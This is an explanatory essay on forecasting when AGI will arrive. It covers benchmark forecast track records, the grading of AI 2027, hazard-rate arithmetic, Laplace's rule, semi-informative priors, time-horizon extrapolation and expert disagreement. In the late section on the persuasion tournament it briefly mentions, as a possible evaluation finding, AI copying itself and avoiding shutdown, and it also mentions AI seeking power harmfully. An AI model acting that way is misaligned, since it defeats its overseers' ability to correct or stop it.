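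The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. It had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but participants who were worried about AI were about as accurate as those who weren't. This finding concerns risks rather than AGI dates, but using track records to choose between AGI timelines presents the same difficulty.

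### Forecasts made since ChatGPT

People who follow AI closely have since predicted benchmarks more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the outcomes:

| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
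| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; the human expert baseline is 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

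Some of this accuracy came from recent news. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time people were submitting their forecasts, so anyone who knew about that result had much less left to predict.

The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, with half expecting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error arose because the revenue figure in the questionnaire was a few months old. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, respondents who assumed revenue would triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

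LEAP's panel has been more cautious about benchmarks. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

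The jump from 7% to 33% was less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader of the institute's article pointed out, the set had just 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved four more problems than any earlier model, but only two that no earlier model had solved. The problems also change over time, so later sets may be harder.

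AI progress had nearly reached a second LEAP forecast before the survey ended. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year, more than eight months after the survey opened. The record at the opening was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, within three weeks of the opening, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

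### Grading *AI 2027*

Detailed scenarios are harder to grade, but two by Daniel Kokotajlo have been fairly tested. The first, from 2021, described AI year by year up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* divides the part covering 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims, of which human graders marked 19 as totally correct. The yearly rows add up to nine partly correct or ambiguous claims and seven wrong ones, though the post's stated totals are eight and six. Claims about later years were less accurate, with one of the nine for 2022 wrong, compared with five of the sixteen for 2024.

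The scenario *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The team later changed this to "more like 75%".

Results varied widely across the measures behind the overall figure. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% at the start to 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%. Progress on METR's time horizon was on schedule compared with a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but about a third too slow compared with the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

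The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the team explained that this score mostly reflects a downward revision of the scenario's early-2025 baseline, so it doesn't mean that AI's contribution grew at a sixth of the expected rate. The original baseline was too high because it was set before a METR experiment found that experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI coding tools.

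The team got 65% by weighting each category equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but seven of those predictions were about computing power, which the team considers less informative than measures of what AI can do.

AI Futures Project calculates that at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would start in August 2027 and end at the close of 2028. To allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

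All these dates assume that the same multiplier applies to the whole scenario, including the period when AI does its own research. The 2025 results can't test this assumption because that period hadn't begun.

### From benchmark errors to AGI dates

The errors of 2022 were large, but how far they should change an AGI date depends on what the forecaster thinks the benchmarks measure. Suppose that in 2022 she expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 and AGI to arrive in 2060. The gold came in 2025, ten years early. Here are three ways she could respond:

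| Her conclusion | New AGI date |
|---|---|
| AI is ten years ahead of schedule, and the rest will take as long as she thought | 2050 |
| All AI progress is faster than she thought by the same factor, so a 25-year gap will take about six years | 2031 |
| Olympiad problems need less general intelligence than she thought | 2060 |

Superforecasters, AI experts and the researchers surveyed in 2022 all underestimated language models, and LEAP's panel did so again after three years of warnings. Several capable groups made the same mistake, which supports moving to an earlier date, though she can't tell from the surprise alone which row is right. It would be strange for someone to leave her date unchanged if she had thought AGI was far off partly because she expected slow progress on such tests.

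Ajeya Cotra's influential "biological anchors" model erred in the same direction for a related reason. It estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to the human brain. Scott Alexander found in a retrospective, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become about four times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

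The best reason not to change the date is that an AI can do well on a test long before it can do the job the test represents. RE-Bench is meant to track AI research, and by the end of 2025 an AI had beaten its human baseline. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. METR's experiment also found that AI tools slowed developers down in early 2025, even though those tools were already doing well on coding tests. The tools have since improved, and in a later survey the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding output, though METR's experiment had shown that developers' own estimates can be unreliable.

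Benchmark forecasts may reveal little about AGI dates. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate overall. They did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's scores but disagree by decades about AGI because only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil.

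AI revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even bullish forecasters expected. Customers pay for what they find useful, so this growth counts against the view that only test scores are improving quickly. But a product can earn billions by helping workers with part of their job, so revenue doesn't measure how close AI is to doing the whole job.

The surveyed researchers seem to have revised their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a great deal on little new evidence. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates for 32 narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Either respondents learned something from ChatGPT about general ability that hardly affected their forecasts for particular tasks, or their answers about HLMI are easy to shift.

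### Confident dates that have passed

Forecasters have also expected too much of AI, most often when they predicted sweeping advances within a year or two. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects examples whose deadlines had passed. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, by his own definition, by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, a prediction Taylor marks as false "in the relevant sense".

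She warns that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to expect the most from AI, so her list can't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic. The list's prediction from the sceptic Gary Marcus was correct, and she underestimated language models in one of her own predictions.

These failures count heavily against anyone who was nearly certain, but very little against a forecaster with a median in the early 2030s, who would have given AGI only a small chance of arriving by the end of 2025. Taylor also lists forecasts for the end of 2026 that can soon be checked, including Musk's that AI smarter than any human at anything would arrive by then "for sure".

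Some careful forecasters have also moved their AGI dates later, as Kokotajlo did during 2025 before moving his earlier again. This suggests that the evidence does not always favour earlier AGI.

The forecasting record supports moderately earlier dates for people whose forecasts relied on slow benchmark progress. The case for earlier dates is much weaker for people who already expected high scores and think most of the delay comes afterwards. They need evidence about how quickly AI is taking over real work, and higher benchmark scores provide little evidence of that.

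The XPT includes a more direct test, a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom says yes, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, a bigger margin than they got from any of the four AI results. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), and almost all of the disagreement will remain.

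## Working out the probabilities for 5, 20, 50 and 100 years

Once a forecaster has defined AGI, she needs a probability for each of the four time horizons. It's easy to pick numbers that each sound reasonable but make little sense together. One way to check them is to convert them into hazard rates, meaning the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before.

### From a yearly chance to a century

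Suppose the hazard rate is *h* every year. The chance that one year passes without AGI is then 1 − *h*. For *T* years to pass without AGI, every one of them must do so, and the chance of that is 1 − *h* multiplied by itself *T* times. The cumulative probability of AGI is the remainder:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

The formula can also convert a probability into a yearly hazard. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years thinks there is an 80% chance it won't. The fifth root of 0.8 is about 0.956, so the yearly hazard is about 4.4%. If that hazard never changes, it also determines the probabilities for 20, 50 and 100 years. For example, 20 years is four five-year periods, and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, so the chance of AGI within 20 years is about 59%.

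| Within 5 years | Yearly hazard | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6% | 11% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 34% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 40% | 9.7% | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Many people who would say 20% for the next five years would hesitate to say 99% for the next hundred. They can either lower the five-year figure or say that the hazard will fall at some point, in which case they should be able to explain why.

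The hazard for a year differs from the probability that AGI arrives in that year. At a constant 4.4%, the chance that AGI arrives in the twentieth year from now is only about 1.9%, because it will probably have arrived before then. A constant hazard also means that the forecaster learns nothing from years without AGI. If five years pass without it, she again gives it a 20% chance of arriving within the next five.

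### Adding too much and raising too little

Tetlock and colleagues use a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war to illustrate two common mistakes. Over a century, the correct cumulative probability is 63.4%. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

Adding the yearly probabilities is fairly accurate over short periods. At 4.4% a year, the sum for five years is 22%, close to the correct 20%. But the sum for twenty years is 88% instead of 59%, and for fifty years it is an impossible 220%. The sum is too high because it includes the full 4.4% for later years, even in futures where AGI has already arrived.

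Averaging is an extreme case of a well-documented tendency to underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. A milder case is raising one's probabilities only slightly as the horizon grows. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within 5 years, 30% within 20, 35% within 50 and 40% within 100 is implying a yearly hazard of 4.4% for the first five years, 0.9% for the next fifteen, about 0.25% for the thirty after that and 0.16% for the last fifty, which is less than a twentieth of the starting value.

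She may have a good reason, such as believing that AGI will come from today's methods or not at all. If she has no such reason, she has probably stayed close to her first figure. Tetlock and colleagues point out that this habit can hide another mistake, because someone whose first figure is much too high may end up with a sensible long-range figure by failing to raise it enough.

### Checking a real forecast

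Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI gives about a 20% chance within five years, 50% within twelve and 90% within a hundred. The yearly hazard, which is the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, can be calculated between any two of these dates. From year 5 to year 12, the chance of no transformative AI falls from 80% to 50%. Dividing 0.5 by 0.8 and taking the seventh root, for the seven years, gives a 0.935 chance of no arrival in each year, so the yearly hazard is 6.5%.

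| Years from now | Chance of no transformative AI, start to end | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 100% to 80% | 4.4% |
| 5–12 | 80% to 50% | 6.5% |
| 12–100 | 50% to 10% | 1.8% |

We can estimate the probabilities for 20 and 50 years by assuming that each rate stays constant within its span. Twenty years from now is eight years after Ord's median. At 1.8% a year, the chance of no transformative AI falls from 50% to 43% over those eight years, so the chance of arrival within 20 years is 57%. The same method gives 75% within 50 years.

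Rounding alone doesn't explain the early rise. If "about 20%" meant 22%, the hazard would still go up, from 4.8% to 6.2%. Ord also gives a 10% chance within three years, which implies a hazard of about 3.5% for the first three years and 5.7% for the next two.

The hazard drops suddenly after year 12 only because there is no published figure between the median and the 90% date. A hazard that stays at 6.5% until year 20 and then falls to 1.3% fits Ord's figures equally well, but gives a probability of 71% within 20 years and 80% within 50. His 20-year probability is therefore uncertain by at least 14 percentage points for anyone working from the published numbers.

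### Why a hazard might rise and then fall

A rising hazard makes sense if AI can't yet do the job but is getting closer. Someone who thinks AGI still needs two or three advances should give it very little chance of arriving next year and a better chance a few years later, when some of those advances may have happened.

One reason to expect a later fall is that developers can't keep increasing computing power at the present rate. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Part of that growth came from higher spending. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, a run ten years later would cost $59 trillion, roughly half of what the world now produces in a year.

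Suppose each doubling of training compute has a 2.9% chance of producing AGI. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles about 2.3 times a year, so the yearly hazard is 6.5%. If growth slows to 50% a year, compute doubles only about 0.6 times a year, and the hazard falls to 1.7%. These rates are close to Ord's before and after his median.

The calculation assumes that computing power drives progress. If researchers find better algorithms, or AI systems start doing much of the research themselves, that could make up for slower growth in computing power and keep the hazard high after spending levels off.

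The other reason is that present methods may never produce AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that large language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. According to Sarma and colleagues, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. If present methods can produce AGI, they will probably do so within a couple of decades of heavy investment. Each year without AGI therefore makes LeCun more likely to be right about these methods and lowers the hazard for the following year.

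### Starting from the years without AGI

The formula connects the four probabilities, but the forecaster still needs a starting estimate. The simplest source is the number of years people have tried and failed to build AGI.

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely something is to happen again when we know only how often it has happened before. His rule of succession gives the chance of success on the next trial as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), after *s* successes in *n* trials. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real results. Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely.

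Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts, he believed that the Earth was 5,000 years old and that the sun had risen 1,826,213 times. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that it won't rise tomorrow. Many people thought this absurd and rejected the rule, ignoring the explanation Laplace had given with it.

The field of AI dates from 1956, so there have been about seventy yearly trials and no successes. The chance of AGI in the next year is therefore 1 in 72, or 1.4%. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the chance for the following year is 1 in 73, and so on. When these yearly chances are compounded, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of AGI within *T* years is *T* ÷ (71 + *T*). That gives 7% for 5 years, 22% for 20, 41% for 50 and 58% for 100.

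These figures rest on an absurd starting point. In a 2021 Open Philanthropy report, researcher Tom Davidson pointed out that the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. The answer also depends on how long a trial is. The chance within the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*. He also made the number of imaginary successes, *v*, adjustable, because it controls how quickly failures reduce the forecast. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

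1 ÷ (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100 and fifty years pass without success. With *v* = 0.1, the yearly chance falls to 1 in 600, which Davidson thinks is much too big a change. With *v* = 10, it falls only to 1 in 105, which he thinks is too small a change. He mostly uses *v* = 1, which gives 1 in 150.

He calls the resulting forecasts "semi-informative priors" because they use a little background knowledge but nothing about how AI works. The table applies his formula as of October 2026, with *v* = 1 and seventy years without AGI.

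| First-trial probability | Next year | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 7% | 22% | 41% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 23% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

The probabilities depend almost entirely on the first column. Davidson chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, after comparing AGI with other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he allowed for a longer wait. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak.

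Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a shorter guide to the method, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. This is apparently a slip, because a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 leads to roughly a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Putting 4% into the formula would give a much higher forecast than Davidson's.

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research work as a trial or, separately, each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. Both were growing quickly, so many more trials fell before 2036. His best guess for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research work and 15% with computing. His combined estimate, which gave some weight to AGI being impossible, was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

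Parts of that calculation now look dated. The lower of his two spending assumptions, that the largest training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, seems much too low. Sarma and colleagues put the big technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion a year.

The method's main weakness is that it deliberately leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that it hadn't yet produced AGI. She wouldn't know that AI can now write software. In 2021 Davidson thought leaving out such evidence made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. In 2026 it seems more likely to make them too low.

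His report is still useful against the argument that AGI must be very far off because past attempts have failed. Seventy years of failure lower a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 370. Anyone who thinks AGI has almost no chance in the next two decades must therefore rely mainly on some other reason to think it is extraordinarily hard.

### Extending the trend in task length

The most popular current method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. A forecaster chooses the time horizon that she thinks would amount to AGI, or to some milestone on the way, then multiplies the number of doublings needed to reach it by the time each doubling takes.

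In May 2026 METR put the record task length at 80% success at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Sarma and colleagues report that task length at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that the doubling may have sped up since. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months. The table applies both rates to the May record, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

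| Target, at 80% success | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | End of 2029 | Late 2032 |
| Ten working years | 12.7 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

The six dates span a little over four years, although the hardest target is ten times as long as the easiest. When something doubles every few months, even a large mistake about the target changes the date by only a year or two.

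This makes the method look more precise than it is. It assumes that the trend will continue and that an AI that can do long enough tasks of this kind will be AGI. Forecasters can't test either assumption with the trend data. As Sarma and colleagues note, extrapolation can't predict a plateau or a breakthrough, and nobody knows how closely such measures track general intelligence. Forecasters should treat the dates as conditional on both assumptions, then estimate how likely the assumptions are to hold.

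The required success rate also matters. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models an AI as having the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its success rate therefore falls as tasks get longer, just as the chance of no AGI falls over the years under a constant hazard. Under this model, the longest task an AI can complete 80% of the time is about a third as long as the longest it can complete half the time.

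By the same reasoning, the task length at 99% success is about 1/22 of the length at 80%, and it takes about four and a half doublings to close that gap. Requiring 99% success instead of 80% therefore adds about a year and a half to the dates in the four-month column and more than two and a half years to those in the seven-month column.

### Models based on computing power

Before METR's measurements existed, the most influential forecasts were based on computing power, especially Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model. Sarma and colleagues report that its original median was about 2050 and that later analyses using newer trends moved the central date to around 2030.

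Such models depend on how much computation it takes to train AGI, and estimates vary enormously. One estimate in Davidson's report is the amount a human brain performs in its first thirty years, equivalent to about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Another is the amount performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

Developers would take about 24 years to get from the lower figure to the higher one if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, and almost a century if it grew by 50% a year. The lower figure was also a poor guide on its own. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about a third of that much compute. At the growth rates Sarma and colleagues report, the largest training runs would have passed the lower figure within about a year, but they haven't produced AGI.

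A forecaster who treats the higher figure as an upper limit gets a hazard that rises instead of falling. Suppose she is sure that AGI needs between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, and thinks each of the 20 tenfold steps is equally likely to be the one that produces it. The first step has a 1 in 20 chance of producing AGI. If the first ten fail, the eleventh has a 1 in 10 chance, and if nineteen fail, the last must succeed. A long tail therefore makes little sense for someone who is confident that enough computing guarantees AGI and that developers will keep adding it.

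### Mixing three hypotheses

A forecaster can combine these methods. She can write down several hypotheses about how hard AGI is, work out the four probabilities under each, and average across the hypotheses for each time horizon, giving more weight to those she finds more plausible.

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives 40% to a "fast" hypothesis, in which current trends lead to AGI after an average wait of 7 years. She gives another 40% to a "middle" hypothesis, in which AGI needs several new ideas and the average wait is 30 years. She gives the last 20% to a "slow" hypothesis, in which researchers are missing something fundamental and the average wait is 200 years.

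Each hypothesis has a constant hazard. If AGI can arrive at any moment, an average wait of *m* years gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*) that it arrives within *T* years. The yearly hazards for the three hypotheses are then 13.3%, 3.3% and 0.5%.

| Hypothesis | Weight | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (7 years) | 40% | 51% | 94% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
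| Middle (30 years) | 40% | 15% | 49% | 81% | 96% |
| Slow (200 years) | 20% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| Weighted average | | 27% | 59% | 77% | 86% |

The 27%, for example, is 0.4 × 51% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.2 × 2%. She must average the probabilities, not the waits. The average wait is about 55 years, and a single constant hazard with that average would give only a 9% chance within five years. The slow hypothesis would lower the five-year figure far more than its 20% weight justifies.

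The averaged forecast has a very long tail. It reaches 50% after 13.5 years, in 2040, but its 80% band runs from spring 2028 to 2171. None of the three hypotheses has a falling hazard, yet the hazard of the mixture falls steadily as the years pass without AGI:

| If AGI hasn't arrived after | Weight on fast | Weight on middle | Weight on slow | Hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 40% | 40% | 20% | 6.7% |
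| 5 years | 27% | 46% | 27% | 5.2% |
| 20 years | 6% | 50% | 44% | 2.6% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 33% | 67% | 1.4% |
| 100 years | 0% | 11% | 89% | 0.8% |

If the fast hypothesis is true, AGI will almost certainly arrive within twenty years, so twenty years without AGI would nearly rule that hypothesis out. The slow hypothesis would gain the probability that the others lose, because a long delay is likely if it is true. Laplace's rule has a long tail for the same reason. It averages over every possible hazard rate, and each failure shifts probability towards the lower rates.

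The starting weights should reflect what she believes today, after accounting for the seventy years without AGI. If she chooses them by looking at recent progress and then lowers the weight on the fast hypothesis again because of past failures, she will probably count the same evidence twice.

To see which weights matter at which horizon, she can change them and recalculate:

| Weights (fast, middle, slow) | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
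|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 27% | 59% | 77% | 86% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 31% | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 26% | 55% | 71% | 81% |

Moving ten percentage points from the middle hypothesis to the fast one raises the five-year probability by almost four points and barely changes the hundred-year probability. Moving them to the slow hypothesis instead lowers the hundred-year probability by almost six points and the five-year probability by only about one. The twenty-year probability changes by four or five points in either case.

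So to improve her five-year forecast, she should spend her time on whether current trends lead to AGI. For the hundred-year forecast, she should think about what could make AGI extremely hard or prevent it altogether. If the slow hypothesis meant that AGI never arrives, her hundred-year figure would fall from 86% to 79%, while her five-year figure would stay at about 27%.

An obvious flaw in the example is that the hazard is highest in the first year, at 6.7%, though AI is presumably further from AGI now than it will be in three years. Davidson's report deals with a similar problem by treating AGI as several achievements that must all happen. The forecaster can do the same here by splitting the fast hypothesis into two successive steps, each with an average wait of 3.5 years. The average total wait is still 7 years, but AGI within the next year now requires both steps to happen in that year.

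This lowers her probability for the next year from 6.7% to 2.8% and her five-year figure from 27% to 23%. The twenty-year figure rises slightly to 60%, and the 50- and 100-year figures don't change. Her yearly hazard now starts at about 1.4%, climbs to almost 7% after five years and falls to 2.5% after twenty. The curve has much the same shape as Ord's, but she doesn't have to predict when spending on computing will level off.

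## How far to move towards people who disagree

A forecaster who has estimated the probability of AGI within 5, 20, 50 and 100 years will soon meet someone who defines AGI the same way and has read the same evidence but gives very different numbers. Whether she should change her estimates depends on why they differ and how likely the other person is to be right.

### Why informed people still differ

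Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three questions that nobody can settle yet: whether current methods are enough for AGI, whether AI will speed up its own development, and how quickly the economy will adopt it. People also disagree about how much weight to give history.

Dario Amodei thinks current methods are enough to reach AGI. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, and he expects AI that is good at coding and research to help build the next generation. People who share his view point out that performance has improved predictably as computing power and data have grown by several orders of magnitude. Yann LeCun thinks language models lack too much to get there, and he has proposed a different design that would learn about the world by observing it. Some sceptics go further and doubt that current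 systems could invent the methods that would replace them, in which case people would have to invent those methods before AGI could be built.

To judge which side is right, Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more get better at tasks that are truly new to them. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores wouldn't favour either.

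Two people who agree on how much work is left before AGI can still give dates a decade apart if they disagree about how much AI research will speed up. Suppose both think AGI needs another 20 years of research at today's pace. If the pace never changes, AGI arrives in 2046. If it doubles after four years and again after another four, the first eight years complete 12 years' worth of work and the remaining eight years' worth takes two, so AGI arrives in 2036.

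The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead expects AI to speed up research slightly at first, then modestly, and only later dramatically. AI companies have the best data on this, but their staff have reasons to emphasize AI's contribution. Even honest reports can be wrong, as in METR's experiment, where developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

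The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that very capable systems could adapt to each workplace and learn on the job, which would remove the usual obstacles to adoption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A study of Denmark found little effect on its labour market through early 2024, but both sides would expect a lag at this stage, so the finding hardly helps to choose between them. The dispute affects an AGI date only if the definition of AGI requires wide use, or if slow sales leave developers with less to spend on computing.

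The argument about history is partly about which history to use as a base rate. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the others from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Data about AI could not show which base rate was relevant.

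### What months of argument achieved

Debate has done little to close such gaps. The XPT took 169 forecasters through four stages over four months and gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The forecasters debated threats to humanity rather than AGI dates, so this is only indirect evidence about timelines.

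Karger and colleagues say the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed weak evidence about the future as ideal reasoners would. It's less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and feel freer to do so when nobody can check their forecast for decades. As evidence, they report that the people who saw the most danger in AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were.

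The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts can also be reasonable, since someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2030s should give a low risk for the next few years and a high one for the century. Misjudging what other people think is harder to excuse, and it matters for anyone who wants to defer to her peers, because she may move towards an estimate they don't hold.

The 2023 project was a follow-up with only 22 people, who worked together for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

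The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures cited a reason from outside the debate, the new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain why their estimates stayed far apart.

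The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar body that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would worry more if these abilities were demonstrated. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

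Otherwise, the two groups were mostly watching for different things. The developments that seemed most likely to change minds in the concerned group were about AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. For the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public argument, seemed unlikely to change many minds in either group.

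On average, the answer to the METR question would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Such a small effect isn't surprising. If two people agree on how likely a finding is, and have already allowed for it in their forecasts, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, because if one answer would narrow the gap, another would widen it.

The groups hardly disagreed about AI capabilities this century, but they disagreed widely about what would follow from AGI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

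### Disagreement between people and doubt within each

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the spread in a group's forecasts of the US economy comes from disagreement between its members and how much from each member's own uncertainty. Economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth and other outcomes. They then answered again assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

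The method relies on a standard identity. The variance of a pooled forecast, which measures its spread, equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. The paper applies this to the AI scenarios as well as to the forecasters, which splits the spread of the economists' forecasts into four parts:

| Source of spread | GDP growth in 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 |
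|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

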